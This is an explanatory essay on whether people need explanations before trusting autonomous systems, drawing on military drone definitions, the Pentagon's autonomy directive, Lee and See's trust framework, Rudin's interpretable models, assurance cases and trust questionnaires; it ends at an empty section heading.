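# Explanation and human trust in autonomous systems: the case for it, and how trust is measured in man-machine teams

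## Autonomous systems, remotely controlled drones, and what trust means

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a goal, within limits that people have set. Examples include self-driving cars, patrol boats that work out their own course, and aircraft that find their own way round bad weather. The people who supervise these machines or work beside them have to decide how much to leave to them, and much engineering and official policy assumes that they need an explanation of a machine's decisions before they can trust it. That assumption needs to be tested by experiment as well as examined in theory.

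Trust matters because misplaced trust and misplaced distrust both do harm. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of each. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

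### One patrol flown three ways

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed, unarmed aircraft patrols two hundred kilometres of coast at night, looking for small boats in trouble. A coastguard officer on shore waits for its reports. Halfway through the patrol, a bank of icy cloud moves across the route.

Suppose first that a remote pilot flies the aircraft from a cabin on land, with a stick and a screen. She sees the cloud and turns inland. The pilot decides, so the officer has to predict a colleague's behavior from how cautious she is, whether she is tired, and how well she knows this coast. The officer also depends on the radio link, since without it the pilot can neither see nor steer.

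Now suppose that a planner typed a list of waypoints into an autopilot that afternoon, with a rule for what to do if contact fails. The aircraft flies straight into the cloud because the planner set its route hours ago and included no instruction for ice. Anyone who reads the list knows what the aircraft will do next, so the officer's difficulty is predicting the weather and judging whether the plan still suits it.

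In the last version, the officer gives the aircraft the task of finding boats and sets limits on its area, minimum height and fuel reserve. Its software decides everything else, including the route. It may pass north of the cloud, go under it, or skip the far end of the coast. The officer now has to predict these choices in circumstances that nobody wrote down beforehand.

*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, divides systems into automatic, remote and autonomous, which are the usual terms. An automatic system, such as a proximity fuse, carries out a preset function when triggered and cannot adapt beyond its programming. A remote system may steady itself or track an object without help, but a human operator controls it from a distance and makes the decisions. An autonomous system interprets its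 surroundings, evaluates conditions and selects actions to pursue its programmed goals, with no direct human control at the moment of decision. A remotely controlled drone is therefore an uncrewed vehicle whose decisions a person makes from a distance, but the word "drone" alone does not specify which kind of system is meant.

An officer who relies on a remotely controlled drone trusts a pilot and a radio link, while one who relies on an autonomous system trusts the machine's choices. The officer can ask the pilot why she turned, and can look up an autopilot's next move in its list. But when an autonomous aircraft turns north, the reason is in its software, and someone has to build a way to get it out. Autonomous systems therefore create a need for explanation that remotely controlled drones do not.

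Prediction fails badly when the person and the machine have different goals. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of scientific advisers, counted this mismatch among the main barriers to trust, according to The National Interest's *The Pentagon Worries That We Don't Trust Our Drones*. Its example came from airline accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to hold the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around, a manoeuvre to abandon the landing.

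Real aircraft are harder to classify than the three patrols. The US Air Force called its Predators, Reapers and Global Hawks "remotely piloted aircraft". Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, accepted the label for the Predator and the Reaper, which pilots flew by stick and rudder, sometimes from the other side of the globe. The label fit the Global Hawk less clearly, because it largely flew itself while a person directed it with a keyboard and mouse. Scharre asked whether piloting means physically handling the controls or being in command of the aircraft and answerable for where it goes. The National Interest described the Global Hawk as "semi-autonomous", because it followed a preprogrammed flight plan and pilots on the ground stepped in to change course or height. It needed far less handling than a Predator, but people still chose its route. By the definitions above,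 that is mostly automatic flight under remote supervision, much like the patrol with the list of waypoints.

Many machines mix all three kinds of control. Annett and colleagues mention a remotely piloted aircraft that navigates automatically while in transit, and an autonomous vessel that occasionally receives new tasks by radio. They worry that labels could mislead commanders. If a drone sold as autonomous actually depends on a remote operator, its commander will expect too much of it once an enemy jams the radio. A commander may also not realise that a drone described as remotely operated can select targets and could attack without him. They recommend describing each function separately and saying which subsystems are automatic, which a person controls remotely, and which make their own choices. This would also help in studying trust, since someone may have good reason to trust an aircraft's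 steering but not its judgement of what it has seen.

### The Pentagon's definitions

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons only by who or what selects their targets, which is the most important choice in using a weapon. Under its glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Some of these systems are operator-supervised, so an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to them. The glossary separately defines a remotely operated platform as any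 craft under the active control of an operator who is not on board.

A single aircraft can be both remotely operated and in one of the weapon classes, because the classes depend on who picks the target rather than where the operator sits. Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapon systems. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, points out a small change of wording in notes for CNAS (2023). The new text replaces "manned and unmanned platforms" with platforms "remotely operated or operated by onboard personnel". Scharre had long objected to "unmanned" because it suggests that no person is involved. The coastal patrol falls outside the directive because the Department exempts unarmed platforms, regardless of how they navigate.

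These definitions mix what a weapon can do with what its users let it do. A weapon counts as autonomous if it *can* select targets, and as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. On a plain reading, a drone that could choose its own targets but waits for approval under standing orders meets both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a possible real example, the Altius drones made by the American firm Anduril. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a person who watches and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the person "in the loop". The crew of such a drone has to trust a machine whose autonomy could change with an order, without any change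 to the hardware.

Just Security also argues that the Pentagon has never made clear how narrow a "specific target group" must be. This is a little unfair, since the glossary expressly rules out a general class or type of target, such as a particular model of tank, but the article describes a case that remains hard. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected each tank.

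The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and tactics and periodically review that training, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes.

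Another clause calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that the personnel must be able to explain the technology. The directive does not require a weapon to give reasons for a particular decision. The Pentagon relies on testing and verification, together with training, doctrine and tactics, for "sufficient confidence" in these systems. So the best-known official rules on military autonomy require a good deal of general understanding, but not the kind of explanation that the claim about trust refers to.

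The directive took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. On 24 July Just Security described the update as still pending. The deadline passed by the end of September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text is the last confirmed version. The Pentagon has already revised its doctrine on targeting, which is a separate document. According to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision, approved in April 2026, describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's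 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Trust and reliance

For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that some agent will help her reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions are necessary, because the question of trust would not arise if the coastguard officer knew exactly what the aircraft would do, or lost nothing when it failed.

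Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers have defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the act of doing so. They separate these ideas using an older psychological framework by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its advice, however the operator feels about it. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also matter. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on is not worth the effort.

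People can also rely on a system more than they trust it. An officer handling three other emergencies may let the aircraft choose its route even though she thinks it chooses poorly. Another officer, who thinks it chooses well, may steer by hand because regulations require it. A researcher who counts how often each officer takes over is measuring reliance, and would misjudge both officers if she treated that count as a measure of trust.

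*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief on military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish its tasks. This definition is close to what Lee and See would call a belief about the machine, and it leaves out vulnerability. The brief also quotes a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which says that trust is not an innate trait of the machine. Engineers often confuse the two when they speak of building trust into a system. They can build in trustworthiness, but the person may or may not trust the system as a result.

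Lee and See also define several terms for how well trust matches capability. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the machine can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts each function or mode of the machine on its own merits, rather than holding one opinion of the whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows capability from moment to moment and from one situation to another, rather than changing only with long-run changes in capability.

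In an invented example, the autonomous patrol aircraft picks a good route on 95 of every 100 clear nights and 55 of every 100 icy ones. Half of all nights are icy, so the overall figure is 75 in 100. One officer expects 75 good routes in 100 whatever the weather. Her average is exactly right, but her trust has low temporal specificity, so she trusts the aircraft too much on icy nights and too little on clear ones. A second officer expects 78 on clear nights and 72 on icy ones. His trust has poor resolution, because it falls by only six points when the aircraft's capability falls by 40. A third officer knows all the route figures but assumes that an aircraft so good at finding its way must be equally good at recognising a boat. Her trust lacks functional specificity.

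The corresponding faults in behaviour are overreliance, following the machine when it is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See use Parasuraman and Riley's older terms, misuse and disuse, for much the same failures. They caution that reliance is seldom simply on or off, since people use some modes and not others.

Overreliance can occur even when a person's trust is perfectly calibrated. On clear nights the aircraft is right 95 times in 100, and the officer cannot tell which five decisions will be wrong. If she is well informed, she will leave it alone every time. On the five bad nights this counts as overreliance, but any other policy would have rejected more good routes than bad ones. To do better, she would need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones as they happen, which is one thing an explanation might provide.

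### Explanation, transparency and teaming

An explanation is an account of why the machine made, or will make, a particular decision. For the patrol aircraft, it could be a line of text attributing the turn north to ice ahead. The explanation is faithful if the ice actually caused the turn. Transparency is the continuous display of the machine's goals, reasoning, expectations or uncertainty, such as a screen showing the planned route, the forecast behind it and the expected fuel margin. Writers often use the two words interchangeably, and official texts use "transparent" for anything from a status light to auditable data. The distinction matters because a display can help an officer see what the aircraft is about to do without explaining any particular choice.

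Trust can rest on more than explanations and transparent displays. Lee and See sort its grounds into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Explanations and transparent displays mostly inform people about process. A track record, which is past performance that a user has seen or been told about, informs them about performance. So does assurance, the evidence from testing, verification and certification that a system will behave as required, though users receive it secondhand. Lee and See note that people similarly trust engineers they have never met, because of the training and regulation behind the profession.

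People also infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who has watched an aircraft avoid ice for a month will form a view of how it does so, and someone who has studied its method will form a view of how often it will succeed. According to Lee and See, trust based on several grounds can be quite stable, while trust based on only one tends to be fragile. They expect operators to trust automation more readily when they can understand its algorithms. But they also hold that trust guides reliance when a machine's complexity makes a complete understanding impractical, which is in tension with the idea that understanding has to come first.

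These questions are most pressing in man-machine teaming (now more often called "human-machine teaming"), where a person and a machine do different parts of one task and depend on each other. Scharre takes his model from "advanced chess", which Garry Kasparov started after he lost to the computer Deep Blue, and in which a human player uses a chess program to evaluate moves and try out alternatives. Military versions include supply convoys in which uncrewed trucks follow a lead truck driven by soldiers, and the autonomous wingmen that air forces are now test-flying beside crewed fighters. Konaev and colleagues write that a soldier driving in such a convoy would need to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. They propose that engineers build in a way for the driver to ask the system what-if questions and get answers in the driver's own terms. These answers explain the system's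 behavior in advance, and the driver wants them mainly to predict what it will do.

Taken literally, the claim that people need an explanation before they can trust a system means that trust is impossible without one. A crew that came to trust its aircraft over two hundred uneventful flights, without any explanation of the aircraft's choices, would be a counterexample. People often use the same words for weaker claims: that explanations raise trust, that they bring trust closer to what the machine can do, or that they help people catch its mistakes. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the others. For example, a fluent but false explanation could raise the coastguard officer's trust on nights when it ought to fall.

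## The arguments for and against requiring an explanation

The claim that people need an explanation before they can trust an autonomous system can mean that they will not rely on a machine they do not understand, that they should not rely on one, or that explanations help them rely on it at the right times. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and different evidence would count against each.

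If the statement describes how people behave and allows no exceptions, one counterexample refutes it. A more careful version says that people rely less on an unexplained machine than on an explained one with the same track record. To refute that, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same machine, explain its decisions to only one group, and find that both let it act equally often.

If the statement is about how people should behave, evidence of how they actually behave cannot refute it. But its defenders would have to give it up if they accepted that an unexplained machine had done better than every available alternative and that someone had still been held properly responsible for its failures. Better results alone might not persuade them, because some people would object even to safe unexplained machines on grounds of responsibility.

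The claim that explanations help people rely on a machine at the right times is the easiest to test. It fails if people who receive explanations are no better at telling the machine's good decisions from its bad ones than people who receive none. The experimenter has to count the good decisions people reject as well as the bad ones they catch.

### A hundred yes-or-no answers

Suppose a machine examines 100 radar images, reports whether each one shows a boat, and is right 90 times. A coastguard officer who accepts every answer is also right 90 times.

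Now the machine explains each answer, and the explanations lead the officer to reject some of them. Because there are only two possible answers, she gains a point for each wrong answer she rejects and loses one for each right answer she rejects. If she rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones, she scores 87, which is lower than the 90 she would have scored without explanations. If she rejects the same 6 wrong answers but only 3 right ones, she scores 93.

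If the machine gives A right answers, and the officer rejects W wrong answers and R right ones, her score is A + W − R. An explanation therefore improves on accepting every answer only if it leads her to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

This is harder when the machine is more accurate, because she has more right answers to reject by mistake. Let p be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that she rejects, and f the share of its right answers that she rejects. The explanation helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf, so c/f must exceed p/(1 − p). That threshold is 9 at 90 per cent accuracy and 99 at 99 per cent. The officer who scored 87 with a 90 per cent accurate machine rejected 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of only 6.

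Some users start out suspicious of the machine. Without explanations, a suspicious officer might reject 5 wrong answers and 20 right ones, for a score of 75. If explanations persuade her to reject only 2 wrong answers and 3 right ones, her score rises to 89, even though she now misses three mistakes that she used to catch. For such a user, an explanation helps if it increases W − R. But telling her that the machine is right 90 times in 100 could have persuaded her to accept every answer, for a score of 90. An experiment on suspicious users therefore needs a group that sees only the track record. Otherwise, researchers may credit explanations with an improvement that the track record alone would have produced.

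The rule also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Suppose all 100 answers are "no boat". If the officer accepts a wrong one, she leaves people in the water, and if she rejects a right one, she sends out a lifeboat for nothing. With the explanations that lowered her score to 87, she would have found six more boats and made nine wasted trips, which most coastguards would think worthwhile. If the machine has to name the type of vessel, however, an officer who rejects a wrong answer must still choose the correct type. If she does so half the time, rejecting 6 errors gains her 3 points, and rejecting 3 right answers cancels that gain.

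### What a reason adds to a track record

An explanation supplies what Lee and See call process, but people do not need to know a machine's performance, process and purpose before they begin to trust it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators read a written description of what the automation was for and had high trust in its purpose from the start. Other workers, adapting to new technology in their plants, went from trial and error to understanding and then to faith. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available, in no fixed order. The trust of the operators who read the description is difficult to reconcile with the claim that people will not trust what they do not understand, since they knew the machine's purpose but had no reasons for its particular decisions.

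The best argument for giving reasons is that they help in situations the track record does not cover. By the usual statistical standard, two hundred flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 in 100, and even that figure holds only if the next flight resembles the previous ones. Suppose the patrol aircraft encounters smoke from a burning tanker for the first time and turns inland. The officer cannot use its record to judge the turn. But if the screen shows ice as the reason and she knows that the air is at twelve degrees, she can tell that something is wrong and send the aircraft back.

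She succeeds because she knows something the machine does not. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a real case of the same difficulty. COMPAS, a commercial score used widely in American courts, estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again. It does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to combine the two themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A judge who could see what went into the score would know to consider the seriousness of the crime as well.

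But the judge needs to learn only once that the score omits the current crime, and she could learn it in a training course. Much of what operators need to know about process is similarly general. Lee and See mention air traffic controllers whose trust became more appropriate after training on how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation. The patrol aircraft in the earlier example chose good routes on 95 of every 100 clear nights and 55 of every 100 icy ones. If the officer can choose a good route herself on 70 icy nights in 100, she should leave the aircraft alone in clear weather and take over in ice. With equal numbers of clear and icy nights, that raises the share of good routes from 75 to 82.5 per cent without any explanations. Explanations of particular decisions have to improve on this. They are most likely to do so in conditions too rare to have a track record,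 when the operator has independent knowledge to check them against, such as the thermometer reading that gave the officer her only reason to doubt the report of ice.

Some researchers on autonomous systems go further and hold that appropriate trust is impossible without explanation, assurance and some form of recourse, so that people can obtain compensation when the system does harm. They point out that an autonomous system may find a good solution that no person would have thought of, and that this can look exactly like a malfunction. Explaining such a decision would reduce R, the number of right answers that people reject in the arithmetic above. They also cite physicians who, in the early days of medical expert systems, thought the ability to explain advice was the most important feature and did not insist on perfect accuracy. This is good evidence of what physicians wanted but weaker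 evidence of what they would refuse to use, and the researchers themselves call for experiments to find out when people will trust autonomous systems.

Explanations might also encourage people to start using an autonomous system. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a machine they distrust, and so never see enough of it to change their minds. An officer who always steers by hand will have no track record to judge by, and a few sensible reasons on the screen might persuade her to let the aircraft steer itself. A supervised trial period would also get her to use it, and would teach her how often the aircraft is right rather than how reasonable its explanations sound.

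The argument from responsibility applies even if explanations don't improve anyone's score. If a boat sinks off the part of the coast that the aircraft skipped, the officer may have to tell an inquiry why nobody searched there. "The aircraft decided not to, and I don't know why" would be a poor answer. An explanation of the decision would help the inquiry find the fault and the families prove their claim.

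An inquiry takes place afterwards, however, so it needs good records more than an explanation on the officer's screen that night. Compensation need not depend on explaining the fault either. New Zealand, for example, insures residents and visitors against personal injury through a national scheme. Rudin's worry about responsibility concerns incentives. A company can profit from a complicated risk score without answering for individual predictions, while a prisoner may serve extra years because somebody mistyped an entry. Explaining the score to the judge would not change who bears that loss. It could even help the company, which might argue that the judge had seen the reasons and accepted them.

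### Relying on what nobody fully understands

Lee and See hold that trust guides people's reliance on machines too complex to understand completely. This is an argument against requiring an explanation. If people had to understand a machine completely before trusting it, they could already predict its behaviour and would have little need for trust.

This argument works against a demand for complete understanding, but few people make that demand. An advocate of explanation can reply that the officer wants to know why the aircraft turned north, not to study its source code. Lee and See would partly agree, because they advise designers to simplify the algorithms or show intermediate results that operators can follow. They also advise showing the system's past performance and purpose, and aiming for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

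Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better. Suppose a complex classifier gets 94 of 100 radar images right, but the officer using it doesn't understand it and rejects 1 of its wrong answers and 4 of its right ones. Together they score 91. A simpler machine gets only 90 right, but she understands it well enough to reject 6 wrong answers and 3 right ones, and they score 93. Lee and See call the complex machine more trustworthy and the simple one more "trustable". They leave open how often it is worth giving up capability for understanding, and how far a better interface or better training could avoid the need to. The officer could also have scored 94 by accepting all the complex machine's answers, so the case for the simple one depends on her being unwilling or forbidden to do that.

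Sometimes there is no time for an explanation. Lee and See recommend giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. The ground collision avoidance system on some American fighters works this way, taking control when a crash is seconds away. A pilot can learn beforehand what the system does and read afterwards why it acted, but cannot evaluate an explanation during the manoeuvre.

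The fullest case for putting accuracy before explanation comes from medicine. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London complains that professionals often overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which rely on statistics instead of individual judgement. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because doctors can follow its reasoning is putting the doctors' comfort ahead of patients' health. If an opaque scanner finds 95 of every 100 tumours and an understandable one finds 90, choosing the understandable one means missing five more tumours in every hundred.

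Those who argue this way add that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors trusted these drugs because patients got better. Meanwhile, some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, and could sincerely tell patients that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

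An explanation is better evidence in a field with good theories. A structural engineer can justify the thickness of a beam from well-established mechanics, and another engineer can check the calculation. Much of medicine has no comparable theory, so a careful trial is better evidence of whether a treatment works than any account of how it works. The patrol aircraft makes decisions of both kinds. Engineers understand fuel consumption and icing well, so the officer or her colleagues can check a reason for choosing a route. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a particular pattern of pixels is a fishing boat, so a reason for that judgement would be much harder to assess.

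Both sides have cited the same hospital case as support. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients in most danger. The researchers chose a transparent model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma, over a more accurate neural network.

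Defenders of opaque systems reply that the prediction was correct for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care without testing it for that purpose. They want regulators to approve each system only for tasks where trials have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. This is sound, but somebody has to notice that the two uses differ. A trial that measured only how well the model predicted deaths under existing care would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would probably have asked why.

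The comparison with drugs is also weaker for autonomous machines, because a doctor decides whether to give each patient aspirin, while an autonomous system makes the equivalent decision itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine but no equally compelling case against every medical AI that lacks explanations. The collision avoidance system is an exception to any simple rule against autonomous black boxes. It is autonomous and gives no reasons when it acts, but it performs one narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly.

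### Building the machine so that it needs no explaining

Rudin thinks much of this debate starts too late, after a company has already chosen to build a black box. She uses the term for a model that is too complicated for any person to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. The usual way to explain a black box is to build a second, simpler model that imitates its answers. The legal scholars Boris Babic and I. Glenn Cohen, quoted by the trade news site HealthExec, distinguish explainable AI from interpretable AI. Explainable AI finds a simple function that "closely approximates the outputs of the black box", but the black box still makes the decisions, whereas interpretable AI uses the simple function to make them.

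Rudin argues that an imitation of a black box cannot be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which. Even if the two always agreed, the explanation could misrepresent how the black box reached its answers. For example, a risk score might use a person's age and criminal record but not race. Because all three are correlated in American data, an imitation could reproduce most of the scores with a rule about race. A defendant given that explanation would be told, falsely, that the court considers him dangerous because he is black.

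Her alternative is to limit the form of the model from the start. For predicting rearrest, she presents a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items of information. A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries independently, about 73 in every 100 COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

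CORELS chooses the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for length:

error rate + λ × number of rules

The designers use λ to set how much accuracy they will give up for a shorter list. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of candidates is enormous, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

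Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its explainable AI programme with a well-known chart showing accuracy falling as interpretability rises, which she criticises because it was not based on any data. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained far more by reading its models to find errors in the records, then correcting them. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

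This proposal is compatible with London's concern for accuracy, since it would never require a hospital to use a less accurate model. London and Rudin differ on how often a hospital has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin, who has worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, writes that she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. In most of her examples, the data are meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests, whereas an autonomous vehicle starts from camera and radar signals. Rudin grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. For the patrol aircraft, her argument supports a route planner that the officer can read, but gives much less reason to expect a readable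 boat detector.

Some critics think Rudin dismisses approximate explanations too quickly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can improve a clinician's working understanding of a black box, make clinician and machine more accurate together, and help the clinician justify a decision. One of Rudin's own examples also suggests that such explanations can be useful. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient's lungs. Rudin says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. An engineer hunting for faults can tolerate some misleading explanations because she can investigate each one before acting, but an officer with thirty seconds to decide whether to send a lifeboat has no time to check them.

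An interpretable model does not automatically make its users better at catching errors. A rule that accurately describes how the model works can still be wrong in a particular case, and its clarity may make users more likely to accept it. Users may also mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, a doctor could wrongly conclude from the pneumonia model that asthma protects the lungs. Rudin shows that simple models can match complicated ones and are easier to correct, but her evidence does not address whether the people using them reject more wrong answers than right ones.

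### Assurance as a substitute

Most passengers cannot explain how an airliner's autopilot works, but they board because regulators, engineers and pilots have checked it. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, would put such checking at the centre of the debate. He considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified circumstances. To give them that confidence, its developers write an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, each backed by evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for its intended use.

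Tate's definition of trustworthiness requires a system to dependably do its job and avoid doing harm, and it also requires the people who work with the system to dependably use it correctly. An assurance case for the patrol aircraft might therefore cite sea trials as evidence that the aircraft finds at least 90 per cent of small boats in moderate seas, and mathematical analysis of the control software as evidence that it never descends below its minimum height. It might also cite exercises with real officers as evidence that trained officers take over when they should.

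Tate calls the demand for explanation "an incomplete notion of assurance". He thinks explanations are useful exactly when they improve appropriate reliance or increase people's confidence in the claims of the assurance case. However, a bad explanation can also increase confidence. Tate gives an example of reassurance that had little to do with engineering. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This was irrelevant to regulators, but Tate thinks it might well have influenced the public.

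Assurance can also improve results more than explanation can. In the 100-case example, good explanations raised the score from 90 to 93. If engineers spent the same effort on testing and repairs and cut the machine's errors from ten to three, an officer who accepted every answer would score 97. But she would know from an assurance case only that three answers in a hundred are wrong, not which three. Tate accepts that operators' needs differ from those of the commanders who authorise a system. Operators need to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as on testing.

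Results from laboratory tests of assurance or explanation may also not hold in practice. Tate describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary practice, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One suggested reason is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

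The main objection to assurance as a substitute for explanation is that nobody can test an autonomous system in every situation it may meet. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, explain that engineers traditionally test each piece of critical software in isolation and rely on later tests of the whole system to reveal how the pieces interact. Some aviation safety standards also imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which software that learns or adapts in use may not do. Lyons and colleagues quote the conclusion of a 2014 US National Research Council report that, for adaptive systems, verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient to engender stakeholder trust".

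They also point out that civil aviation certifiers rely heavily on a remote human pilot to handle whatever the tests did not cover. This undermines the idea that certification can replace the operator's understanding, because the certificate is valid only if the operator notices trouble and steps in. If the patrol aircraft's approval assumes that the officer will take over in an unfamiliar situation, its makers must give her a way to recognise one.

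That could be a warning that the weather is outside the range in which engineers tested the aircraft, and need not explain each decision. Lyons and colleagues also describe systems that check their own behaviour against built-in limits while they operate, adjust it if necessary and report their status to the operator. An aircraft that checks its height in this way can stay above the minimum without the officer's help. Neither the warning nor the checks would catch a poor route that stays within the limits in ordinary weather. For people who work with such systems, Lyons and colleagues recommend combining transparency, including information about the system's goals and limitations, with training in varied scenarios where operators can see how it behaves under pressure.

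## Measuring trust by asking people

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so most ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. Much of the evidence on explanations therefore depends on what people mean by the ratings they give.

A researcher might ask the coastguard officer whether she agrees that the patrol aircraft chooses good routes in bad weather, that she usually gives a new machine the benefit of the doubt, and that she would let the aircraft fly tonight without watching it. She could agree with any one of these statements and reject the other two.

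*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) applies to machines a model of trust between people at work that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. In the model, a person starts with a propensity to trust, which comes from personality, culture and past experience. She then judges how trustworthy the other party is by its ability, its benevolence (whether its motives agree with hers) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles she accepts). Trust is her willingness to make herself vulnerable to the other party. If her trust outweighs the risk she sees, she acts on it, and the outcome changes her judgement for next time.

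The officer's answer about routes measures perceived trustworthiness, her answer about new machines measures propensity, and her answer about tonight's flight comes closest to measuring trust. An explanation might convince her that the aircraft chooses good routes and still leave her unwilling to stop watching it. In that case, a researcher who asked only about routes would wrongly report that the explanation had raised her trust.

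Kohn and colleagues warn that the benevolence and integrity parts of the model fit machines least well. They recommend choosing a questionnaire by the part of the model it covers, since many mix several parts under the label "trust".

### How a scale is made and judged

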